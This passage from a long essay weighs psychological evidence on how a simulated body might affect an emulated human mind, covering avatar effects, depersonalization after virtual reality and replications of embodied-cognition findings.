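The 46 experiments that Ratan and colleagues analyzed had 3,867 participants and an average correlation of 0.24. But the smaller experiments found larger effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. All six experiments with 30 or fewer participants found correlations of at least 0.37, while the 11 with 120 or more averaged 0.18. A statistical correction for missing studies also reduces the overall average to 0.18.

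Ratan and colleagues point out that the larger effects in small studies might be real, since elaborate virtual-reality equipment could strengthen the effect while limiting how many people a laboratory can test. A later meta-analysis of 56 experiments by Beyea and colleagues offers some support, because it found stronger effects in headsets than on flat screens. Its average effect, 0.23, was almost the same as Ratan's. The participants in Ratan's data were about 21 on average, and people become less open to social influence after early adulthood, so the effect may be weaker in older people.

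Researchers have tried new avatars more often than they have repeated old experiments. *The Absence of Athletic Avatars’ Effects on Physiological and Perceptual Responses* (Kocur, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. Kocur's group had previously found that athletic avatars lowered people's heart rate and made exercise feel easier. In the 2023 study, 32 people cycled for 20 minutes in an athletic body and another 20 minutes in an unathletic one. Their heart rates didn't differ significantly, and their ratings of effort were about five times more likely if the avatar made no difference than if it did.

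Kocur and colleagues suggest that the participants didn't feel enough ownership of the bodies, or didn't associate them with fitness. Either is possible, but almost any failed result can be explained this way after the fact. Experiments on avatar gender have also given mixed results, and one with 120 people found a correlation of 0.02. The Proteus effect probably exists, but nobody can yet reliably predict which features of a body will produce it.

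### What a correlation means for one person

If half the participants receive the altered avatar and scores follow a bell curve, a correlation r corresponds to a gap between the group averages of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. For r = 0.24, d is 0.48 / 0.97, or about 0.49. The chance that someone with the altered avatar scores above the average of those without it is the share of a bell curve lying below 0.49, which is 69%. With no effect, it would be 50%.

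| Correlation | Source | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of scoring above the other group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Yee and Bailenson's attractiveness experiment | 0.87 | 81% |
| 0.24 | Average of 46 experiments | 0.49 | 69% |
| 0.18 | The same average, corrected for missing studies | 0.37 | 64% |

So an altered avatar would move between 14 and 19 of every 100 people from below a threshold to above it. The calculation can't show whether everyone shifts slightly or a few people shift a lot.

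Ordinary variation in mood could easily hide a change this small in one person during one conversation. A lasting change matters more. People usually differ from one another more than they differ from themselves from week to week, so a lasting shift of half a standard deviation could take someone outside their own normal range. And if a company ran a thousand copies of a fair-minded negotiator in imposing bodies, the extra toughness wouldn't average out across them.

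### Changing bias and solving puzzles

The experiments that come closest to showing a change in values put white people in black virtual bodies. They usually measure racial bias with the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people pair black and white faces with pleasant and unpleasant words. Peck and colleagues found in 2013 that light-skinned women showed less bias after time in a dark-skinned body. In 2016 Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater reported a reduction in bias that was still present a week after the last session.

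These results are less certain than they look. Ratan and colleagues give correlations of 0.39 for the first study, based on 30 people, and 0.37 for the second, based on 59. A doctoral thesis by Aviles, with 236 people, found 0.15. The average of the three, weighted by sample size, is about 0.21. A change in reaction times is also very different from a change in how someone treats other people.

A black avatar can have the opposite effect. *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* cites two studies in which people who played a black character in a computer game had more aggressive thoughts and feelings, apparently because the avatar evoked a stereotype. Banakou and Slater's group reported in 2020 that the reduction in bias depended on social context and disappeared when the virtual crowd was hostile. Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues also conclude in *Five canonical findings from 30 years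 of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (2025) that the effects of taking another person's perspective depend on context and long-term evidence is scarce. An engineer therefore couldn't count on a particular body to make someone more tolerant.

In the best-known experiment on how a body affects thinking, Banakou, Kishore and Slater (2018) gave young men a virtual body resembling Albert Einstein's. These men did better on a puzzle-solving task than men given an ordinary body, and showed less bias against old people. Each group had only about 15 men, so the correlation of 0.37 has a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.64. Even if the improvement is real, it may reflect effort or confidence, since changing someone's appearance doesn't give them new knowledge. The opposite risk deserves more attention for an emulated researcher, because a body they associate with incompetence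 might make them give up too early. Ratan and Sah found that people did worse on a mathematics test with a female avatar than with a male one, in line with a sexist stereotype.

### Years in the same avatar

No experiment has kept people in an altered body for months, so there are two plausible guesses about what would happen.

The effect might fade. According to self-perception theory, people rely on their appearance when they are unsure what they feel, but an emulated person would have decades of memories about what they are like. People also notice a body less once it is familiar. People beside the virtual pit reacted less strongly after their first visit, although their reaction was fear of a place, not a response to their own appearance.

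The effect might instead build up, because other people respond to the body too. Yee and Bailenson deliberately excluded these responses by showing the stranger a neutral avatar in place of the participant's. In ordinary life, people may defer to someone tall, who then comes to expect it. In an experiment that Kocur and others published in 2020, pairs of men solved puzzles together, and a man's performance depended partly on whether his avatar looked like Einstein to his partner.

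Evidence from long-term gamers slightly favours persistence. Yee, Ducheneaut and colleagues (2011), in *Do men heal more when in drag?*, followed 1,040 users of a virtual world and found that people playing a character of the other sex took on the role that stereotypes assign to that sex. In *Online and On My Mind*, Chandler, Konrath and Schwarz asked gamers about their own body size and their character's. Most players' judgements of their own bodies shifted towards the character's only if they were asked about the character first. Players who saw the character as central to their identity showed the shift even without being asked about the character first. But all these players chose their characters, perhaps because they already wanted to behave or look that way.

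Both guesses could be right, because the effect of noticing one's own body could fade while the effect of other people's reactions grows. Software could separate these effects by showing an emulated person one body and their colleagues another. If the colleagues always saw the original face, any remaining change in behaviour would have to come from how the person sees themselves.

### A body that looks like the original

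The obvious precaution is to copy the person's original appearance. *Am I Still Me?* (Fiedler, Merz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Thirty-five people did exercises and quizzes in a real laboratory, then in a virtual copy of it with three photorealistic avatars: a scan of themselves, a stranger of the same gender and a stranger of the other gender. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their sense of owning the body at 6.7 for their real body, 4.8 for the scan of themselves, and 2.6 and 2.2 for the strangers.

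Fiedler and colleagues also trained a program to recognise people by how their head and hands moved. It identified people by comparing new recordings with earlier ones made in the lookalike avatar. It got 13% wrong when the new recordings were also made in the lookalike, and 27% wrong when they were made in either stranger's body. Looking like someone else evidently changed how people moved. But participants' answers to a questionnaire about the Proteus effect didn't differ between avatars, so an emulated person might not notice such a change.

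The lookalike didn't preserve people's movements completely either. The program's error rate was 21% when it compared recordings from the real room with each other, and 52% when it compared them with recordings from the lookalike. The headset might explain much of this gap, since the picture lagged behind movement by about an eighth of a second. People also always used the real room first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. The program's results came from only 14 people, and the program couldn't identify what had changed in their movements.

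An avatar's resemblance to its user can also affect the user. Ratan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more anxious about public speaking when their avatar looked like them, and another in which people preferred brands they had seen their own likeness endorse. The anxiety may be what those people would feel on a real stage, in which case the lookalike preserved their character better than an avatar that didn't look like them. The advertising result is more worrying, because anyone who controlled an emulated person's likeness could use it to influence them.

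Copying a person's appearance would remove the most obvious reason for them to start acting like a different sort of person, but engineers would still have to decide which version to copy. Someone scanned at 80 might want the body they had at 30. Reinhard's results suggest that a younger body could make them walk faster. If they also became bolder, their friends might find it hard to tell whether the cause was the avatar or being free of pain.

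## Would a poor simulated body cause depersonalization?

An emulated person could have a body that looks exactly like the original and still feel cut off from it. Depersonalization is a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's body, and derealization is a feeling that one's surroundings are unreal. Psychiatrists diagnose depersonalization-derealization disorder when either persists and causes distress. A poor simulated body might cause this disorder, since the symptoms sound much like the effects of missing bodily signals. But most people with the disorder have nothing wrong with their bodies, so the resemblance could mislead.

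### The disorder and its course

According to *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* (Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson, 2022), patients with the disorder say they feel as if they were in a bubble, or as if a pane of glass or a fog stood between them and the world. Their thoughts seem automatic and their emotions are blunted. Some feel like robots, or feel as if they are watching their own perceptions from outside and wonder whose they are. They still know that the feeling is false, according to *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions in Individuals With Depersonalization*. A patient may say that the street looks like a film set without believing that it is one.

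*Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* estimates that about 70% of people have a brief episode at some point and that 2% have the disorder, though other estimates are nearer 1%. Symptoms seem to be more common in younger people. *Impact of depersonalization on the course of depression* cites surveys that found clinically significant symptoms in 11.9% of students aged about 16, but in only 0.8% of a community sample with an average age of 55. The disorder usually begins before 25, so people scanned late in life would be well past the usual age of onset. This is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary aging doesn't involve anything like getting a new body.

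Doctors often miss the disorder. Michal, Adler and colleagues (2016) note in *A case series of 223 patients with depersonalization-derealization syndrome* that it hardly appears in German health records, although surveys suggest it is about as common as anorexia. Episodes lasting minutes to weeks often pass without treatment. Chronic cases can last for years, and Gatus and colleagues report that drugs, psychological therapy and magnetic brain stimulation don't reliably relieve them.

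Many patients are also anxious. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults*, a review of 49 studies, reports that 41% to 43% of patients in two large series had an anxiety disorder. In one study of panic disorder, 49 of 61 people had felt detached or unreal while panicking, though figures from other samples range from 8% to 83%. But in most of the studies, the detachment rose and fell independently of the patient's anxiety or depression, so it isn't just a by-product of them.

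*Lifting the veil* suggests that people with derealization can still judge normally whether a particular image looks real. An emulated person might likewise find no fault with a simulated apple but still feel that the whole kitchen was unreal, and better graphics might not help.

### Too much control, or failed predictions

The psychiatrists Mauricio Sierra and Anthony David explain depersonalization disorder as excessive emotional control. On this view, the front of the brain suppresses the regions that generate emotion, and the body's reactions weaken too. This might help someone stay calm in a car crash, but in the disorder the suppression persists and experience loses its emotional quality. Consistent with this explanation, patients sweat less than usual in response to threats.

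Anil Seth, Keisuke Suzuki and Hugo Critchley instead base their explanation on the brain's predictions about the body. According to *Losing Ourselves*, they think people feel present in the world when those predictions successfully account for signals from inside the body. In depersonalization disorder, they think, the predictions are too imprecise to do this, so both the self and the world seem unreal.

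Gatus and colleagues extend this idea by adding competition between the senses. In predictive theories, the brain gives each source of information a weight that depends on its precision, meaning one divided by the variance of its errors. If predictions about the inside of the body have a typical error of σ₁, and information from sight, movement and context has a typical error of σ₂, the share of the weight that goes to the bodily predictions is

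w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

In an invented example, someone's sense of their own heart rate has a σ₁ of 5 beats per minute and a σ₂ of 10, so the bodily share is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01), or 80%. If erratic signals tripled σ₁ to 15, the share would fall to 31%. Gatus and colleagues think that people in this position build their sense of self mainly from what they see and do, and so come to feel detached from their bodies.

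Some experiments support these theories. People with more symptoms of depersonalization feel the rubber hand illusion more strongly. Seeing a face being touched also improves their ability to notice a weak touch on their own cheek more than it does for other people. Sight therefore seems to have an unusually strong influence on how they sense their bodies. These findings are correlations, though. Patients also appear to detect their own heartbeats about as accurately as anyone else, which is some evidence against a theory that blames faulty sensing of the body's interior.

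Neither explanation was meant for emulations, but they imply different things about a faulty body simulator.

| Fault in the bodily signals | If the cause is over-control of emotion | If the cause is imprecise prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A constant delay | No direct effect, unless it frightens the person | Brief symptoms, until the brain learns the delay |
| A delay that keeps changing | The same, but fright is more likely | Lasting symptoms |
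| A flat signal that never responds | Weaker bodily emotion, but no detachment | Few symptoms at rest, more in a crisis |
| No signal at all | Weaker bodily emotion, but no detachment | Severe at first, then uncertain |

The difference between a constant and a changing delay follows from Gatus and colleagues' claim that the brain can learn errors that stay consistent. That claim suggests that engineers should accept a slightly late signal if speeding it up would make its timing irregular. The last row is uncertain because the brain might stop expecting signals from the body, or might keep expecting them for years.

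The theories also imply different repairs. If a faulty simulated heartbeat had made someone's predictions less precise, a steady and accurate one should gradually restore that precision. If fear had triggered the emotional damping, the person might stay numb even after engineers fixed the heartbeat, and would need calm and reassurance more than better software.

Gatus and colleagues propose an experiment in which people watch a virtual chest whose breathing lags further and further behind their own. They predict derealization first, then derealization and depersonalization together, then depersonalization alone. An emulation would allow a cleaner test because software could delay the internal signal itself, which would be too invasive in a living person. But they also suggest that people in the last stage may still feel derealized and be unable to report it, which would make almost any order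 of symptoms fit the theory.

### Detachment after virtual reality

Virtual reality headsets are the closest thing to a direct test, because they replace some of the usual sensory signals and leave others unchanged. In 2010 Aardema and colleagues reported that virtual reality temporarily weakened people's sense of being present in the real world and made them feel dissociated, especially if they were easily absorbed in things.

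*Out-of-Body Experience in Virtual Reality Induces Acute Dissociation* (van Heugten-van der Kloet, Cosgrave and colleagues, 2018) reports larger changes in an experiment at a museum open day. Twenty-five visitors wore a headset connected to a camera about three metres in front of them, so they saw themselves from outside. In exercises lasting up to five minutes, one experimenter touched a spot below the camera at the same moment as another, standing behind the visitor, touched the visitor's real shoulder. The experimenters also copied the visitors' arm movements from behind the camera and threw a ball towards the lens. On a scale from 0 to 4, the visitors' average dissociation score rose from 0.19 to 0.65, and their score for feeling disconnected from their own body rose from 0.12 to 1.00.

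Even the higher scores are low. Some of the rise means very little, because the questionnaire included questions about whether people felt they were looking at things from outside their body or through a wide-angle lens, and they were in fact doing both. The study had no comparison group, and van Heugten-van der Kloet and colleagues acknowledge that participants could easily have guessed its purpose.

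A randomised trial by Peckmann and colleagues dealt with several of these problems. Dolan (2022) reports in *Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* that 80 healthy people played the game Skyrim for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. They answered a standard depersonalization questionnaire before playing, straight afterwards, a day later and a week later. Symptoms tended to rise in both groups immediately after the game, but more in the headset group. The symptoms stayed below clinical levels and had gone by the next day. Since people playing on a screen also felt somewhat detached, the headset can't have caused the whole effect.

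In a separate experiment on lucid dreaming, several participants described mild to moderate dissociation after playing virtual-reality games. *Virtual reality training of lucid dreaming* reports that the dissociation typically lasted one to two hours and suggests that novelty may explain it, since the participants had never used virtual reality before.

In *Immersive Virtual Reality Gameplay Alters Embodiment, Time Perception, and States of Consciousness* (De Pisapia, Polo and Signorelli, 2026), 72 students with no experience of virtual reality played the same 35 minutes of Half-Life: Alyx. A third used a screen, a third used a headset while standing still, and a third used a headset on a treadmill that let them walk in any direction. Both headset groups scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher than the screen group on "positive depersonalization", an agreeable form of detachment. The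 treadmill group also scored 0.88 standard deviations higher than the screen group on feeling disembodied. Overall scores for altered consciousness didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The treadmill result counts against the idea that missing bodily signals cause the detachment. Walking should have supplied some of the signals that players who stood still lacked, yet those who walked felt no less disembodied. But walking in a harness on a slippery dish doesn't feel much like normal walking, and wrong signals may cause more detachment than missing ones. Some of the people who reacted worst also probably dropped out of the study. Of the 68 people who started in a headset, 16 dropped out with nausea or dizziness, and among those who finished, people who felt sicker had higher overall scores.

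### Months of use, and nowhere to go back to

Short experiments can't show whether the effect builds up over time. In *Real Virtuality*, Madary and Metzinger (2016) warned that long immersion might damage the mechanisms that make people feel in contact with the world and their own bodies, so that heavy users would come to find the real world unreal. They acknowledged in a footnote that this causal link was only speculation.

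The best evidence so far is against the idea that depersonalization builds up with time spent in virtual reality. *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* (2023), by Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann, reports a survey of 754 users. After allowing for other factors, it found no linear relationship between symptoms and the amount of time people had spent in virtual reality over the previous six months. Symptoms were more common among younger women and people who had longer sessions. They were also more common among newer users, whereas experienced users should have had more of them if symptoms simply accumulated with use. However, people who felt detached may have given up their headsets, which would make long-term use look safer than it is.

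Users who felt more strongly that the virtual body was theirs also had more symptoms. The cause may be switching between bodies. Someone who has settled into a virtual body has more readjusting to do when the headset comes off, and every study above measured how people felt after that point. An emulated person would switch only once, so this finding may not count against giving them a body that feels like their own, which is the aim of emulation. Madary and Metzinger describe heavy users as shifting their sense of reality entirely to the virtual environment, which would be a successful adjustment for someone who had to live there.

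But headset users recover in the real world, where all their normal signals return. Nobody has tested whether detachment fades in a person who keeps receiving the signals that caused it. Experience with headsets may also help because people learn that the feeling passes, which an emulated person would not yet have learned at first.

### Is it the likeliest failure?

The case for expecting depersonalization depends mostly on how closely its symptoms match the likely effects of a poor simulated body. People with depersonalization may feel numb, find that their body seems remote, and have emotions without the usual bodily sensations. We would expect the same symptoms in an emulated mind if the simulator sent weak signals from the heart, gut and skin. Patients with dizziness and people with spinal injuries report some of these experiences, and half an hour in a virtual reality headset can produce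 a mild version in healthy people.

Yet people who have lost far more bodily signals than any headset removes often don't feel depersonalized. Ian Waterman says he feels entirely embodied, people with pure autonomic failure have nearly normal moods, and the spinal patients' average score was well below the level that suggests a disorder. Depersonalization disorder usually occurs in people whose bodies work normally, so missing signals are evidently not necessary for it. Stress and panic are much better established as triggers, and the first emulated people would have good reason to feel both.

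Errors in the brain model could also cause depersonalization. Gatus and colleagues cite case studies that link depersonalization to damage in the right parietal lobe, and derealization to damage in regions that process vision. If the same emulated person felt unreal in several well-made simulated bodies, engineers should suspect the brain model.

Other failures are at least as plausible, and each suggests a different fault.

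| Failure | Likely fault | How it would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Panic | Too much simulated carbon dioxide, or an erratic heartbeat | Immediately, from the person's distress |
| Hallucination | Blank or random input to the eyes or ears | From reports, since few deprived volunteers were fooled |
| Phantom pain | A limb that returns no signal | From complaints |
| Detachment | Irregular bodily signals, or fear | From reports, if the person can find the words |
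| Apathy | A monotonous world, or missing hormones | Perhaps only from other people |

These failures can occur together. In the phantom limb study mentioned earlier, *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, about 80% of the patients said before treatment that their body felt strange, and more than half reported numbed emotions. Pain may have caused this detachment, or the lost limb may have caused both the pain and the detachment. Panic could also trigger detachment, so a simulator that briefly made someone feel they were suffocating might leave them detached long after the carbon dioxide level returned to normal.

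An emulated person therefore seems likely to feel unreal at times in the first hours or days, however good the simulated body is. The evidence gives much less reason to expect chronic depersonalization disorder, unless the body's signals stay erratic or the person stays frightened. Over years, apathy may be the greater danger, because an apathetic person has little reason to report a problem.

### Detached judgement

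Detachment might leave a person's reasoning largely intact, so they might still make the decisions they used to make. De Pisapia and colleagues tested their players on resisting distraction and on inventing uses for everyday objects, and found no widespread change after they used the headset. But the detachment was mild, and with 24 people in each group the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

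Losing concern for other people is a bigger worry. Gatus and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with more traits of depersonalization sweated less when they saw a threat to their own body, while people with more traits of derealization sweated less when the threat was to somebody else. This suggests that people react less physically to danger facing others when the world feels unreal, but it doesn't show that they would be slower to help. The gambling results from patients with pure autonomic failure also suggest that judgement can survive a large reduction in bodily responses.

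Some people feel pain in their own bodies when they see others in pain. In one study, they reported more severe depersonalization at such moments than people who don't. Some detachment may therefore come from being affected too much by others, rather than from coldness. If an emulated doctor felt unreal after a day with suffering patients, they might need rest more than changes to their simulated nervous system.

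Numbness would probably do the most damage where people rely on feeling to recognize that something matters. A numb adviser could still explain why a plan was unfair, but might be less likely to notice the unfairness unprompted, or to keep worrying about it and raise it again. Colleagues who tested the adviser with written dilemmas would miss this change. They would learn more by watching what the adviser brought up without being asked, and how much trouble they took over it.

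An emulated person would also lack a reassurance that patients have, which is that the street is real however it looks. Their street would be a simulation, and if they felt that they had no heart or stomach, they would in a sense be correct. Seth and others have suggested that severe depersonalization can develop into the Cotard delusion, in which patients believe that they have lost their organs or even their lives, because the belief explains the feeling. An emulated person would have much better grounds for such a belief, and could move from "this place isn't real" to "nothing I do here matters" without making an obvious mistake about the facts. Their actions would still matter if they were advising people outside the simulation or living among other emulated people, but they might need regular contact with those people to keep feeling that this was true.

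## How much does thinking depend on the body?

An emulated person who felt numb might care less about other people. Some psychologists and philosophers think the body matters to much more than feeling, and that language, reasoning and even the existence of a mind depend on it. Their theories share the name embodied cognition, but they make at least three different claims:

- Bodily states nudge thought. Smiling makes people a little happier, for instance, or standing tall makes them bolder.
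- Concepts run partly on the brain areas that sense and move the body. Understanding the word "throw" would then use some of the machinery for throwing.
- A mind can't exist without a living body.

Popular writing tends not to distinguish these claims. An article in The Conversation argues that a simplified robot body, with fewer senses and movements, would affect an uploaded mind because cognition is embodied. How engineers should respond depends on which claim is true.

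If concepts depend on sensory and motor areas, engineers have little extra to do, because a faithful brain model would already include those areas and whatever they contribute to the meaning of "throw". If signals from muscles or organs nudge thinking, the body simulator would have to send those signals. If minds need living bodies, emulating one in software may be impossible.

If concepts depend on the body, problems could still appear later. Brain areas change with use, as they did in people who wore a robotic thumb for five days. If someone's simulated hands never moved, the brain areas for hands might gradually take on other functions. Studies of people born without hands can help show how much understanding would be lost as a result.

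### Smiling with a pen

In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper asked students to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Some held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, and others between their lips, which prevents one. The first group found the cartoons funnier. Since they presumably didn't realise they were smiling, they didn't seem to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the result became one of the best-known findings in the field.

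*Registered Replication Report* (Wagenmakers, Beek and colleagues, 2016) reports that 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and found almost no difference. One objection was that the replicators had filmed their participants, which might have made them self-conscious.

Supporters and critics of the idea, including Strack, then designed a test together (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022, *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*). They recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries and told them the study was about movement and arithmetic. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some moved particular facial muscles on instruction, and some held a pen. Everyone also posed a neutral face. The main analysis covered 1,504 people, mostly because the researchers excluded anyone who showed any sign of having guessed the purpose.

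On a seven-point scale, people felt happier by 0.49 points after copying a smile and by 0.40 after following instructions to move their facial muscles into one. Both effects are roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Holding a pen in the teeth produced a difference of 0.04, which could easily be chance, though it rose to 0.14 when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding participants. Smiling didn't reduce anger or anxiety. Across the whole experiment, it raised happiness about as much as looking at mildly pleasant photographs.

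For an emulation, how facial expressions affect emotion matters more than how large the effect is. People might infer that they are happy because they know they are smiling, or signals from the face might act on emotion directly. If people infer it, a crude simulated face would do, because they would know what expression they had tried to make. If the signals act directly, the simulation would need to model the facial muscles well. Holding a pen in the mouth was meant to make people smile without knowing it, which would rule out inference. It had little effect on emotion, which favours inference. But gripping a pen also uses the muscles for biting, which may have interfered with the result. And if people do infer their emotions, those who usually notice their bodily sensations more might be expected to show a larger effect, but they didn't.

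### Sentences, postures and clean hands

The best-known behavioural evidence about concepts came from Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from their body. They started moving sooner when the direction matched the action described, so they were quicker to move towards their body after reading "Art handed you the pen". This suggested that people understand such a sentence partly by rehearsing the action.

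*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part in the replication. The team had decided beforehand that a difference under 50 milliseconds would be too small to be of interest. Among native English speakers, the plausible range for the effect was within about 0.6% of zero, or about 12 milliseconds on a response of just under two seconds. An earlier series by Papesh had also failed to find the effect in eight of nine experiments.

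Morey and colleagues caution that this undermines only one kind of behavioural experiment, not other evidence such as brain scans that show motor activity while people read about actions. The scans are also ambiguous, because the motor areas might become active only after someone has understood the word. The effect matters less for emulation than the smiling experiments do, because a good brain model would reproduce it if it were real.

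Power posing would matter more, because it starts with the body. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that people who held expansive postures for two minutes had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol, took more risks in a gamble and felt more powerful. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 and found only that people felt more powerful. In 2016 Carney said she no longer believed the effects were real. The feeling of power has held up better. In 2017 Quentin Gronau and colleagues pooled six preregistered studies and estimated that expansive postures increased it by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Many of these experiments compared expansive postures with hunched ones, so hunching may lower people's confidence more than expansive postures raise it.

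Other researchers tested whether people take bodily metaphors literally. Nils Jostmann and colleagues reported in 2009 that people holding a heavy clipboard judged things to be more important. Rabelo and colleagues couldn't reproduce this for moral questions in 2015, and found signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that people judged wrongdoing less harshly after washing their hands or reading words about cleanliness, but larger replications in 2014 found no such effect.

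| Effect | Original result | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden smile makes cartoons funnier | 92 people, 0.82 points on a ten-point scale | 17 laboratories, 0.03 points |
| A deliberate smile makes people happier | Small, varied effects across 137 studies | 1,504 people, about 0.3 standard deviations |
| Matching sentences speed up movement | 35 people, 155 milliseconds | 1,278 people, about zero |
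| Power poses change hormones and risk-taking | 42 people, both changed | 200 people, neither changed |
| Power poses make people feel powerful | 42 people, an increase | Six pooled studies, about 0.2 standard deviations |
| Cleanliness softens moral judgement | About 40 people in each of two experiments, 0.6 to 0.85 standard deviations | 208 and 126 people, about zero |

The effects that have replicated are on how people say they feel, and in both cases people knew what they were doing with their bodies. The surprising effects on money, morals and language have mostly failed to replicate. An engineer needn't worry that a simulated cup of slightly the wrong weight will distort someone's judgement. It would still be sensible to check that the simulated body doesn't rest in a slouch or a frown, since the person would be in that position all day. Coles and colleagues say that small effects of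 facial expression might add up over time, though many of them doubt it.

### People born without arms

Studying people who have never made the relevant movements is a more direct test of the claim about concepts. Motor simulation theories hold that people recognise an action by silently imitating it in their own motor system. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that, if this is right, someone born without arms should have measurable trouble with tasks that supposedly depend on imitating arm movements. If even one such person clearly does as well as anyone else, imitation isn't necessary for those tasks, though it may still help.

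*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with people whose arms were missing or severely shortened from birth. Despite some variation, they could anticipate, understand and remember arm actions as efficiently as other people. They also saw moving arms slightly ahead of where the arms really were, except when that position would have been awkward for a human body. These people had no arm movements to simulate, yet they showed this bias, which psychologists had taken as a sign of motor simulation.

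*Conceptual processing of action verbs with and without motor representations* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2019) reports a similar result for words. Two people with severely reduced arms decided as fast as they could whether verbs named concrete or abstract actions. One was a man who writes, types and eats with his feet but has never used a saw. If understanding a verb draws on the memory of doing the action, both should have done better with actions they had performed than with those they had not, relative to typical participants, who had performed them all. The experiment detected no such advantage, though with only two people it could have missed a small one.

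A later experiment had more mixed results. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) added three people to the five already tested. The group needed no more footage than the 27 comparison participants to recognise actions in ordinary videos of someone miming, for example, playing the guitar. The researchers then reduced the actor to 12 moving dots. The seven people who lacked only arms recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 in the comparison group. They did at least as well as the comparison group on leg actions, recognising 18 compared with 17. The eighth person, born without arms or legs, had trouble with both arm and leg actions.

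Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier concluded that people could interpret even such sparse displays efficiently without motor simulation. They now think that vision is enough for a familiar action seen clearly, but that motor simulation helps when the view is poor. A crude virtual world, where other people move stiffly or have half their limbs hidden, might be such a case. An emulated adult could at least use motor simulation there, because the brain model would include their motor areas.

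### Reading faces with a paralysed face

Some people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth, recognise facial expressions normally. They should not be able to if people recognise expressions by imitating them. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza, 2020) reports the results of five hard tests given to 11 people with the syndrome. The tests included naming an expression shown for 150 milliseconds, reading a state of mind from the eyes alone, and telling real smiles from fake ones. Two of the 11 performed normally on all five compared with 25 highly educated young adults, and they tended to make the same mistakes as that group.

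The other nine fell short on at least one test, but paralysis probably wasn't their only difficulty. The syndrome often affects eyesight and perception as well, and seven of the nine did equally badly or worse at identifying people by their faces or at hearing emotion in a voice.

Japee (2024), in *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, interprets the evidence differently. Her group tested how faint an expression people could detect and found that people with Moebius syndrome needed stronger expressions. They were also less sensitive to facial movement but had no trouble with the movements and emotions of bodies, so this looks like a specific effect of having a face that doesn't move. The strong theory still fails, because two people managed without imitation, but the results suggest that moving one's own face helps somewhat in reading other people's.

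Like KS, who has had no bodily sensation since birth, these people may have found other ways to do the same tasks while their brains were developing. For an emulated adult, evidence from people who lost a movement later is more relevant:

- Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose motor areas wasted away. Over three years he found it harder and harder to perform actions, but he still recognised them as quickly and accurately as other people.
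- In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements* (Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues, 2020), people born with one hand made more errors than others when judging whether a pictured hand was a left or a right. Amputees didn't have the same difficulty.
- Reilly and Sirigu (2011), in *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand*, note that magnetic stimulation of an amputee's motor cortex can make the missing hand seem to move. The adult brain apparently keeps its model of a hand after the hand has gone.
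- Japee reports that people usually get faster at spotting angry faces with practice, but that people whose frown muscles had been paralysed by botulinum toxin did not.

The first three results are encouraging because they suggest that knowledge gained through a part of the body remains after that part is lost. The botulinum result is a small warning. The people treated could still send the signal to frown but got less feedback from their muscles, and an emulated person with a poorly simulated face would be in a similar position.

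### Would a working vat be a body?

One argument that minds need living bodies comes from Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), who ask in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* what it would take to keep a brain conscious in a vat. The vat would have to nourish the brain, adjust its chemistry from moment to moment, and answer every motor command with the right sensations. They argue that anything able to do all this would be a surrogate body, so the thought experiment couldn't show that a brain is enough by itself. They treat this as the default assumption and leave it to their opponents to show that something simpler would work.

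Someone who hopes to build emulations can accept nearly all of this and reply that the body simulator is the surrogate body. That reply can be checked against the definition in Cosmelli and Thompson (2012), who require a body to be a "self-regulating system" with its own internal processes that can sense and act on the outside world. A simulator that only played back a recorded heartbeat would not meet this definition, but one in which model glucose, temperature and hormones kept one another in balance might. A robot would clearly connect the person to the outside world. A virtual room is more doubtful, though an emulated person who wrote to colleagues outside it would be acting on that world.

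The word "living" makes the claim hard to apply to an emulation. A living brain depends on its body because its cells starve without it, but the computer would keep running if an emulation's simulated glucose ran out. Engineers could program the emulation to stop when the simulated body died, but they could also remove that rule. A defender of the claim can say that a simulated body regulates only numbers. A defender of emulation can answer that the simulated brain also consists of numbers, and that its cells could depend on simulated glucose as real cells depend on real glucose. The emulation's behaviour couldn't settle the dispute, because a faithful emulation would say it was conscious either way.

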